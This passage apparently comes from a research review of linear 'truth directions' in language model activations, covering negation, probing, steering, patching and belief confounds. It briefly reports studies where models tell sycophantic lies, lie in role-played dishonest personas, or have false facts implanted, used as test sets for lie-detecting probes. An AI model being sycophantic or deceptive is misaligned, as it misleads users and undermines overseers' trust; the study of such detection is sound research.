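The probe was perfect in every base model, but only Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also answered perfectly. OLMo 2 ranked true negated statements above false ones only about 71% of the time. Apertus did so about 27% of the time, so it tended to rank the false ones higher. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less reliable, because these models put only about a fifth to a third of their probability on the two answer words.

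OLMo 2 and Apertus judged the plain city statements at or near the ceiling, so the failure is specific to negation. It was worse when Laubrock put the statement before the question, with d′ for the negated statements falling to −0.14 in OLMo 2 and −2.13 in Apertus. The Apertus value corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.07, close to what a model would score if it ignored the "not".

#### Did the answers follow the relation?

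Laubrock fitted a probe to plain city statements and tested it on negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). After supervised fine-tuning, it tended to score the true ones higher (+0.69 and +3.05). Laubrock interprets the negative values as a sign that the probe's direction encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of negation, and suggests that the base models' answers followed this direction.

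Apertus fits this suggestion, since its probe and its answers were both inverted before fine-tuning and both correct afterwards. OLMo 2 fits less well. In the same prompt format, its answers were on the right side (+0.80) while its probe was on the wrong side (−1.28), so its answers must have drawn on something besides that direction. Laubrock did not test whether the answers followed the direction statement by statement, with the model most inclined to call true the negated statements that had the highest probe scores. Two scores can both be inverted on average without agreeing on individual statements.

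The perfect probes may also have picked up the relation instead of truth, because a reversed relation signal does as well as a truth signal on negated statements alone. The title of the study, *Represented but misread*, implies that the base models had worked out the truth of the negated statements and failed to use it. At the end of the prompt, the models may instead have represented the relation and the "not" without combining them. A probe fitted to both affirmative and negated statements would help to distinguish these explanations.

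#### Where fine-tuning made the repair

Laubrock's interventions provide some evidence on this. The first, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. It needed no adapter here because the fine-tuned version started from the base model's weights. On 300 pairs, d′ was 0.63 for the OLMo 2 base model's answers and 3.20 for the fine-tuned model's. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one, d′ was 3.76. With the first 16 layers from the base model, it fell to 0.38. In Apertus, taking the first 8 layers from the base model preserved the improvement from fine-tuning, taking 12 removed most of it, and taking 16 removed all of it. The improvement therefore comes mostly from changes in layers 9 to 16 of 32, which is also where the dominant signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shifts from relation to truth.

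In the second intervention, Laubrock patched activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, at one layer and at chosen tokens. At layer 16, patching the tokens after the statement repaired the base model completely, raising d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 (the maximum for 300 pairs) in Apertus.

The models differed at earlier layers. In OLMo 2, pasting in the fine-tuned model's activations at only the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, although every later layer still had the base model's weights. By layer 20 the statement's tokens transferred nothing, because the information had moved to the end of the prompt. Putting the statement before the question gave a similar result (75% at layer 12), so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even before the question appears. In Apertus, the statement's tokens never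 transferred more than 23%, while the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10.

For OLMo 2, this favours the second reading of the perfect probes. The base model's upper layers could use the truth of a negated statement once the statement's tokens supplied it, so the base model largely lacked the signal rather than the ability to use it. In Apertus, the repair appeared where the model prepares its answer, which fits a change in how the model takes up the information. But patching can't settle this, because activations pasted at one layer contain everything the patched tokens accumulated in the layers below.

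The statement's tokens transferred at most 19% in the 4B Gemma model and 45% in the 12B one. At layer 16 of the 12B model, the instruction and question before the statement transferred about 90%.

Laubrock also steered the models at the end of the prompt, along the difference between true and false negated statements. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a push of two standard deviations moved the answers the right way, and by more than the control directions did, but in the base versions it did not. The steering direction is t_N = t_G − t_P, so if a model's answers depended on both truth and the relation, steering would push them in opposite directions. The lack of an effect in the base versions therefore does not show that they use neither. Laubrock treats the steering as a consistency check.

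#### What the training data taught

The fine-tuning data may explain the repair. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false among the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's data, and estimated about 2,300 such requests in the data for Apertus. In a separate experiment, a small set of examples had a large effect on another judgment, whether a text was written by a human or an AI. Adding 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations raised d′ on new news texts to 4.28, compared with −0.30 without them. The same training lowered d′ on short chat messages to −0.58, because the features that mark news as AI-written mark chats as human-written. Similarly, if a model's true/false training examples were all affirmative, it could learn to answer by the relation instead of by truth, since the two would always agree in those examples.

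### How many directions move the answer

Marks and Tegmark pushed along one direction at a time. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked whether several independent directions would work. They used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion), which had to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. Using gradient descent, they searched for vectors that

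- turned "No" into "Yes" when added to the activations of false statements,
- turned "Yes" into "No" when projected out of the activations of true statements, and
- left the model's responses to ordinary instructions almost unchanged.

A set of such vectors at right angles to one another defines a cone, which contains every combination of them with non-negative weights. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random combinations from each cone and measured the answer switching rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong after the projection. With a single direction, the rate was either 98.6% or 100% in each of the five models. With five dimensions, it was 100% in the 7B and 14B Qwen models and 97.3% in the 9B Gemma model, but only 65.3% in the 3B Qwen model and 27.1% in the 2B Gemma model. They conclude that the truth of simple statements occupies several dimensions in the larger models.

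The datasets they list contain no negated statements, and on affirmative statements t_G, t_P and any direction that favours the word "Yes" could all pass the test. If a language model's answers depend on both truth and the relation, the two-direction model predicts a cone of at least two dimensions, with the relation as one of its edges. So a cone found on affirmative statements can't show that there are several kinds of truth.

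Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the mean difference between true and false statements. In the 9B Gemma model, one vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, while the others had values of around 10⁻⁹. They read this as evidence of further structure that the mean difference misses, but the near-zero values are probably a product of the method. Unrelated vectors in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have cosines of around 0.02, and values as small as 10⁻⁹ normally arise only when a procedure forces vectors to be at right angles.

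*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that successful steering shows a direction affects the output, but not how many dimensions the mechanism has. The study also varied the size of the subspace that it swapped between runs of a model. The effect peaked at between one and five dimensions and got worse at 32 in four of five models, so the number of directions that matter is small but not necessarily one.

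Ying and colleagues found that adding a general truthfulness direction to a model's activations can make right answers less likely relative to wrong ones. They extracted one direction shared by all their kinds of truthfulness data and, after removing what the datasets had in common, 14 directions specific to single datasets. They then added each direction to the output of layer 15 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the change in the difference between the log-probability of the right answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The dataset-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

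These effects are small. A change of 0.05 in log-probability multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.05, and Ying and colleagues say the pushes changed the model's confidence without reliably flipping its answers. They suggest the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that a probe can read this blend but the model does not use it. They also note that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The sycophancy direction did even more harm.

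This result conflicts less with Marks and Tegmark than it seems to, because the tasks differ. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to judge whether a finished statement was true, and a summary of the statement's truth would be useful for that. Ying and colleagues asked the model to recall a fact, and a model can recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain without judging any statement. Their questions also did not vary between affirmative and negated forms, so their result does not show whether the helpful directions represent truth, the relation, or knowledge of particular topics.

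### A push that would separate truth from the relation

The decisive experiment would be to estimate t_G and t_P from a balanced set of affirmative and negated statements, then push the model's activations along each direction separately while it judges new statements of both polarities. The two pushes should have different effects, depending on what the later layers read.

| What later layers read | Adding t_G | Adding t_P to an affirmative statement | Adding t_P to a negated statement |
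|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | towards TRUE for both polarities | no effect | no effect |
| The relation, which they then combine with "not" | no effect | towards TRUE | towards FALSE |
| The relation, ignoring "not" | no effect | towards TRUE | towards TRUE |

The negated statements make this test informative, since the last two rows are the same for affirmative ones. The experimenter should repeat the test at several layers, because a model could read the relation at layer 7 and truth at layer 16. The pushes should be as long as the natural gap between the two groups, with random directions of the same length as a control. Half of the prompts should ask whether the statement is false, so that a push towards truth and a push towards the word "TRUE" would lead to different answers.

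Because τ = r·p, changing only one of the three labels produces a combination that no sentence has. For example, adding t_G to "Paris is in Japan" marks an affirmative statement as true although its relation fails. The model never had such an activation in training and may respond oddly to it. A consistent change has to alter two labels at once. Pushing along t_A changes truth and the relation together, so it cannot show which one the answers follow. Changing polarity together with either truth or the relation would keep the activations consistent and still vary truth and the relation separately.

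No published experiment on factual statements appears to have made these pushes. Yoon and colleagues changed only polarity when they subtracted their negation signal, and they used questions rather than statements. The closest test is in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), which uses a task where the prompt supplies the facts. The prompt gives an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and then a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model has to say whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

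When both sentences describe the same event, the task has the same three labels as the Paris sentences. The assumption's polarity determines whether the event happened, which corresponds to r. The claim's polarity is p, and the claim is true if the two polarities match, so τ = r·p.

Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search. For each label, it learns a small subspace of the activations (64 dimensions here) such that copying only that subspace from one prompt into another changes the answer as a change in the label would. They counted how often the answer matched this prediction, including on controls designed to detect a subspace that carried a different label. The table gives the percentage for the lowest-scoring control.

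| Label | Counterpart | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | r | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Polarity of the claim | p | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Whether the two match | τ | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

At the end of the claim, both models have usable signals for all three labels. By the time they answer, the two polarity signals are weak, and the combined signal controls the answer almost perfectly. In Qwen3-8B, the polarity signals were clearest at layers 14 and 16 and the combined signal at layer 18, which fits the idea that models derive truth from simpler signals. The combined signal also worked for "failed to" and "it is not the case that", although Doan and colleagues had learned it only from "did not".

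This is a clear case in which a model's answers follow something like τ rather than r. It does not settle what happens with "Paris is not in France", because the model had just read the facts in the prompt and, since the names and events were arbitrary, had no stored association to overcome. Doan and colleagues also point out that the combined signal cannot be distinguished from a decision to answer "true" or "false". They chose Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini because both did well on the task, whereas four of the seven models they screened scored below 60% when the events did not match. Models that handle negation badly, like the base version of Apertus, are the most likely to give answers that follow the relation, but nobody has yet run this kind of test on them.

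## What else the general direction could stand for

The negation test rules out a direction that follows only the relation between subject and object, but not one that follows some other property that agrees with truth on both affirmative and negated statements. If such a property has the same value as τ on every training statement, the formula for t_G could equally be returning the direction for that property or the direction for truth. Researchers have proposed several such properties, and the evidence against some of them is much better than against others.

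### Probable text

A language model is trained to predict text, and true statements about familiar facts are usually easier to predict than false ones. A supposed truth direction might therefore only separate expected text from unexpected text. Marks and Tegmark's measurements count against this, because the correlation between truth and log probability changes sign under negation, from 0.85 to −0.63 for the cities and from 0.95 to −0.89 for the Spanish words. If we centre and scale the log probabilities separately for each polarity and then pool equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the correlation with truth is the average of the two figures, 0.11 for the cities and 0.03 for the Spanish words. The correlation with the relation label is 0.74 and 0.92, because r = −τ on the negated statements. So probability is a serious alternative explanation of t_P, but training on both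 polarities largely cancels it out of t_G.

Marks and Tegmark also tested directly whether the probes could be tracking how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. They used a dataset called "likely", which contains no factual claims to judge. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of ending apart learns a direction for expected text. It classified the affirmative Spanish statements accurately, but it did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements are less probable than false ones. If the truth probes had learned only probability, they should have failed on the same sets.

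The steering results are harder to explain. On the affirmative Spanish statements, steering along the "likely" direction changed the models' verdicts almost as much as steering along some of the truth directions. The table gives normalized indirect effects, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch).

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
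|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely", mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| "likely", logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| cities + neg_cities, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the push works because truth and probability nearly coincide on the affirmative Spanish statements, but they list the result among their open questions. In the 70B model, pushing false statements towards "likely" had more effect than pushing true statements the other way, which may be a clue to why the push works. The first push might remove the sign that the last word clashes with what the model had retrieved, which would make a false statement look acceptable. The second would add only a generic sign of surprise, which is a less specific change. If this is right, pushing "does not mean" statements towards "likely" should often move the verdict the wrong way, but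 nobody seems to have tried it.

A probe could also learn from superficial properties other than probability, such as particular words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well a classifier does if it sees only the wording of the statements and none of the model's activations. On most of the truth datasets it scored close to 50%. Trained on the cities and their negations and tested on the negated Spanish statements, it got exactly 50%, while the mass-mean probes got 96% in LLaMA-2-13B and 99% in the 70B model. On the number comparisons, however, a wording classifier trained on "larger than" got 0% on "smaller than", presumably because it learned that statements starting with a high number are true. The 13B probe did hardly better on the same test, at 7%, while the 70B probe got 55%.

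In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a direction calibrated on only fifty question-and-answer triples picked the right option more often than the standard method of choosing the option with the highest log probability. It did better by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. A direction that carried only log probability could not do this. The same direction had a modest AUROC of 0.693 for detecting false answers.

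A weaker version of the rival explanation remains possible. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied three measures of truthfulness to four model families, using statements altered to look less and less like pre-training text, and concluded that the representations rely on superficial resemblance to that text. t_G could still stand for truth rather than probability, because a model may compute truth properly when the wording is familiar but not when it is strange. In that case, t_G would carry a signal only some of the time.

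### What people believe or assert

Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot distinguish true statements from statements that are uncontroversial, widely believed, or believed by educated people. The negation test cannot distinguish them either, because adding "not" to a statement reverses whether people accept it as well as whether it is true.

Separating truth from common belief requires facts that most people get wrong. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) collected such claims, and two of the four examples below come from it.

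| Statement | True | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| The Renaissance began in Japan. | no | no |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury. | yes | no |
| People use only a tenth of their brains. | no | yes |

In that study, the prompt gave a model examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, and the test claims were all surprising truths or common misconceptions. A model that had learned from the examples to judge whether a claim sounds true would do badly. During pre-training, the model went back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, so more training did not steadily improve its performance. The study tested the model's answers, not probes, but the same four kinds of claim, each with its negation, would also suit a test of probes.

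Existing collections cover parts of the design. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are out of date, but the questions still have the right structure. *TruthEval* (2024) sorts 885 statements into facts, misconceptions, conspiracies, controversies, stereotypes and fiction. Its misconceptions separate truth from belief, but its conspiracy theories don't, because they are false and most people reject them. Testing a truth probe on any such set also requires checking that the model knows the surprising facts. If the model has absorbed a misconception, even a perfect truth direction will score that misconception as true.

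Arithmetic avoids part of this problem. Hardly anybody has ever believed or asserted a particular sum with three operations, so there is no popular opinion about it. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on sums also worked, in the later layers, on statements about cities. A direction for "many people say this" should not carry over from sums to cities. The direction could still stand for what a competent person would accept after checking, but for sums and cities that is very close to truth.

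What people used to believe seems to have its own direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false claims that people of some past era believed with false claims they did not believe, and found that the probe separating the two groups is nearly at right angles to the truth probe. We would expect some overlap if the truth probe responded to how often people have sincerely asserted something. The paper cautions that its truth probes were trained on plain facts, so they may track coherence or likelihood on plausible-sounding falsehoods.

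Experiments that change what a model has learned give the clearest evidence that the direction does not follow truth in the world. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents or by putting the facts in the prompt. Truth probes then scored statements that agreed with the implanted facts as true. The effect was strong for answers to multiple-choice questions and more moderate for chat transcripts. Warning the models about false facts and urging them to scrutinise what they took to be true lowered the scores more for facts from a prompt than for facts from fine-tuning.

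A model has no access to the world apart from its training text and its prompt, so t_G can stand for at most what the model's learning supports. But a fine-tuned falsehood is also repeated in the training text, so the fine-tuning experiment cannot distinguish a model's conclusion from repeated assertion. Negation offers a partial control. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G on Qwen3-32B, where it separated true from false statements perfectly within each polarity, and then read the same direction in 15 fine-tuned models, each trained to treat one of four sets of claims as true. The paper also scored each set with its claims negated. If t_G tracks what a model treats as true, negation should lower the scores of the model's own set and raise those of the sets it rejects. If t_G only tracks names and phrases familiar from fine-tuning, the model's own set should score high with or without the "not".

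### Statements that are neither true nor false

All the probes so far assume that a statement is true or false and that one axis records which. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to this, and to two related assumptions. One is that the experimenter's labels match what the model knows, although a small model may never have learned which country Bissau is in. The other is that the last token carries the whole signal. To test the single axis, they built three datasets in which some statements concern things that don't exist:

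| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

A program generated the invented names from the letter patterns of real ones, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed any that matched an existing place, drug or word. About half of the statements in every group are negated. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

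Their own method, sAwMIL, reads every token instead of only the last and trains three classifiers, one each to separate true, false and neither from the rest. They compared it with binary probes, including the difference of means and TTPD. To make the comparison fair, they let the binary probes abstain, using a statistical procedure that returns a set of plausible labels, and counted an abstention as "neither". The binary probes still often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false. So a high score along a direction such as t_G doesn't show that the model has any grounds for the claim.

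They argue against a single true–false axis by measuring the angle between the "is true" and "is false" directions. The cosine would be −1 if the directions were exact opposites, but it was less negative in every dataset, especially for sAwMIL. They also computed an effective rank, which would be close to 1 if both directions lay on one line. It was 1.73 for an ordinary three-way classifier and 1.93 for sAwMIL.

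These numbers do not show that true and false fail to be opposites, because the way the classifiers are set up would produce them anyway. Put the origin halfway between the average true and average false activations, so that these lie at u and −u, and let the average "neither" activation lie at w, at right angles to u. With classes of equal size, a difference of means for "true against the rest" gives ½(3u − w), and "false against the rest" gives ½(−3u − w). The cosine between them is

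(|w|² − 9|u|²) / (|w|² + 9|u|²).

This is −0.8 when w is as long as u, about −0.38 when it is twice as long, and 0 when it is three times as long. In all these cases truth and falsehood are exact opposites on one axis, but both classifiers also have to reject the invented names, and that shared component makes their directions less opposed. The sAwMIL classifiers must also reject the early tokens of each sentence, such as "The city of", which gives their directions another shared component and may explain why they looked the least opposed.

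The result supports the paper's claim of a third signal. Statements about invented names don't sit at the midpoint between true and false, as they would if "neither" meant only a weak truth signal. The third signal could represent missing knowledge or strange-looking names, and we can't tell which from synthetic names alone.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added familiar fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They retrained the truth probe in 21 models with either the fictional or the synthetic statements relabelled as true. The median share of real truths that the new probe no longer classified as true was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. This is a mild test, because the real truths were labelled "true" in every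 training set. The models' answers changed much more when the researchers put 100 fictional or synthetic statements at the start of a prompt and asked about real cities. The models no longer accepted a median of 51% to 53% of the truths they had accepted before if the statements were synthetic, and 17% to 27% if they were fictional.

The correct truth value for a sentence about something that doesn't exist is also open to question. On an old philosophical view associated with Bertrand Russell, such a sentence is false and its negation is true, so "Staakess is not located in Marbate" is a true negated statement. The datasets contain both affirmative and negated statements, so researchers could check whether a model puts the two versions at opposite ends of t_G or in the same place.

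### Truth given what came before

Preceding text also affects probe outputs on statements that are not models' answers. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues placed a premise before a hypothesis and measured how the probe's output for the hypothesis changed. In one dataset, the premises were science facts that supported or contradicted an answer to a school question. In the other, they were descriptions of a picture that the model was not given. The researchers stated each premise and then called it "correct" or "incorrect", so they could negate a premise without changing its content.

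The table gives the average probability that a mass-mean probe assigned to the hypothesis in Llama-2-7B. The probe's training examples had no premises.

| Premises | Hypothesis | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | supported | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Science facts | contradicted | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Picture descriptions | supported | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
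| Picture descriptions | contradicted | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Calling the premise incorrect removed most of its effect for the science facts, as it should, but none of it for the picture descriptions. "Four children are playing in some water" made the probe score "The children are wet" as more likely even after the text had called the description incorrect. This resembles the relation problem, except that the probe misses information in the preceding text rather than in the sentence it scores. Its output reflects whether the premise and the hypothesis fit together, but not the denial.

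Irrelevant text also shifted the probes' outputs. Schouten and colleagues measured these errors relative to the shift that a relevant premise causes. For the probe on science facts, an unrelated premise caused 0.79 times that shift and a string of random characters 0.68 times. On the picture descriptions, both caused about as large a shift as a relevant premise. Probes trained on examples with premises made smaller errors of this kind, around half the size of the relevant premise's effect in the better cases.

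They then moved the activations of the premises along the probe's direction in Llama-2-13B. Pushing an affirmed premise towards "false" lowered the probability of hypotheses it supported by at most about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of hypotheses it contradicted. The model therefore seems to use the direction when it draws inferences from one sentence to the next, but the effect was modest, so other mechanisms may also contribute.

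These results suggest that the direction stands for something like "true, given the text so far". That may be what a model needs in an ordinary conversation. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis of Ravfogel and colleagues gives a reason to expect such a direction, because a model that tracks how reliable a text has been can better predict the rest. When the text is a single sentence, the truth of the statement and the reliability of the text are the same thing. They differ when a true statement follows several false ones, and a direction for reliability should then score the true statement lower than a direction for truth would.

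A text can also contain several points of view. Schouten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and others that used short stories in which a character may hold a false belief. Linear probes could detect both whether a claim was true according to the character and whether it was true in the story. Bare statements don't separate these two kinds of truth, so a probe fitted to them could be tracking either.

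### One truth or several

Another possibility is that t_G combines narrower features, such as ones that respond to truth in a particular language. In that case, a t_G learned only from English statements would fail on French text. Kieron Kretschmar raised this with Lennart Bürger soon after the work on t_G and t_P appeared, and thought the risk was greatest for features that combine truth with some other property by exclusive or.

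Bürger replied that he and his co-authors could not rule this out, since nobody can test every change in the data. He based his case on how well t_G generalises from a narrow training set of simple statements ending in a full stop. It worked on new topics, new kinds of statement, statements with different final punctuation and, most importantly in his view, lies that the model told in role-played scenarios. He agreed that many more tests were needed and doubted whether elementary features exist at all. TTPD lost only a few points of accuracy on German statements, which addresses the specific worry about language fairly well, but the general worry remains because some untested property might still matter.

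Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of this dispute are right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some directions that signal truth in every kind of statement, some that signal it in only one kind, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind of statement finds a mixture of these directions, so its failure on other kinds doesn't show that the model lacks a general one. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already warned that probes trained on one or a few datasets may pick up spurious features. According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset in that study lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, and training on more than 40 datasets recovered most of the loss.

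They trained logistic regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the five kinds of truth in FLEED. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. The probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. Some of this performance could come from the lack of true negated statements in their data, but including fiction and ethics is still informative. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in FLEED, while Dies and colleagues would label it "neither". If a probe for facts about the world also classifies it as true, the direction tracks agreement with an established account more than correspondence with reality.

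Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the sycophancy set, the model answers a science question, then answers it again after a supposed expert has endorsed a different option. Switching to the expert's option counts as a lie. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie because a false one is what the user asked for. The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

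Because the labels in that set are inverted, a probe that tracked literal truth should get an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user should get an AUROC near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither. The 0.28 leans towards literal truth, since a probe trained to prefer false statements in the dishonest role still tended to prefer them outside it.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They take this as proof that a domain-general truth direction exists. But the joint label equals τ only in the ordinary sets. In the expectation-inverted set it equals −τ, just as the relation label equals τ for affirmative statements and −τ for negated ones. To fit both kinds of set, a linear probe has to give more weight to the product of truth and the instruction than to truth itself. The joint probe therefore finds something nearer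 to "the speaker is not lying", and it would be the wrong choice for telling whether a statement made in a dishonest role is true.

The case for many directions of different generality rests on two procedures. One of them repeatedly trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations and trains another. Ying and colleagues used it to extract five mutually orthogonal general directions, and the first one's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on an insider-trading benchmark. However, the five directions may not represent five kinds of truth. Marks and Tegmark point out, using a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues, that removing one direction completely erases a yes/no label only if that direction is the difference between the class means. A logistic regression probe usually points in a different direction. If it lies at 60° to the mean difference, removing it leaves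 87% of the mean difference in place, and the next probe can find the same signal.

The other procedure doesn't have this weakness, because it is designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. After the erasure, probes for that kind fell to chance accuracy. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but each transferred to some kinds and failed on others, and the pattern depended on what had been erased. The kinds of truth therefore share some directions but not all.

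It is also hard to say when two truth directions are different. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes predicted only part of how well one would do on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance of the test activations, Σ, predicted nearly all of it (R² = 0.98):

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B is nearly perfect on its own data, so a probe whose scores correlate with B's must do well there too, which makes the close fit less surprising. Two probes can be almost at right angles and still agree because this model's activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100, so the probes can differ along the rest with little effect on their scores.

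Training can change these relationships as well. Probes fitted to the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, and with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. If t_G is a blend, its makeup depends on the statements used to fit it and on the version of the model. Anyone who reports a general truth direction has to say which kinds of statement it covers, and which label counted as right when truth and honesty required different ones.
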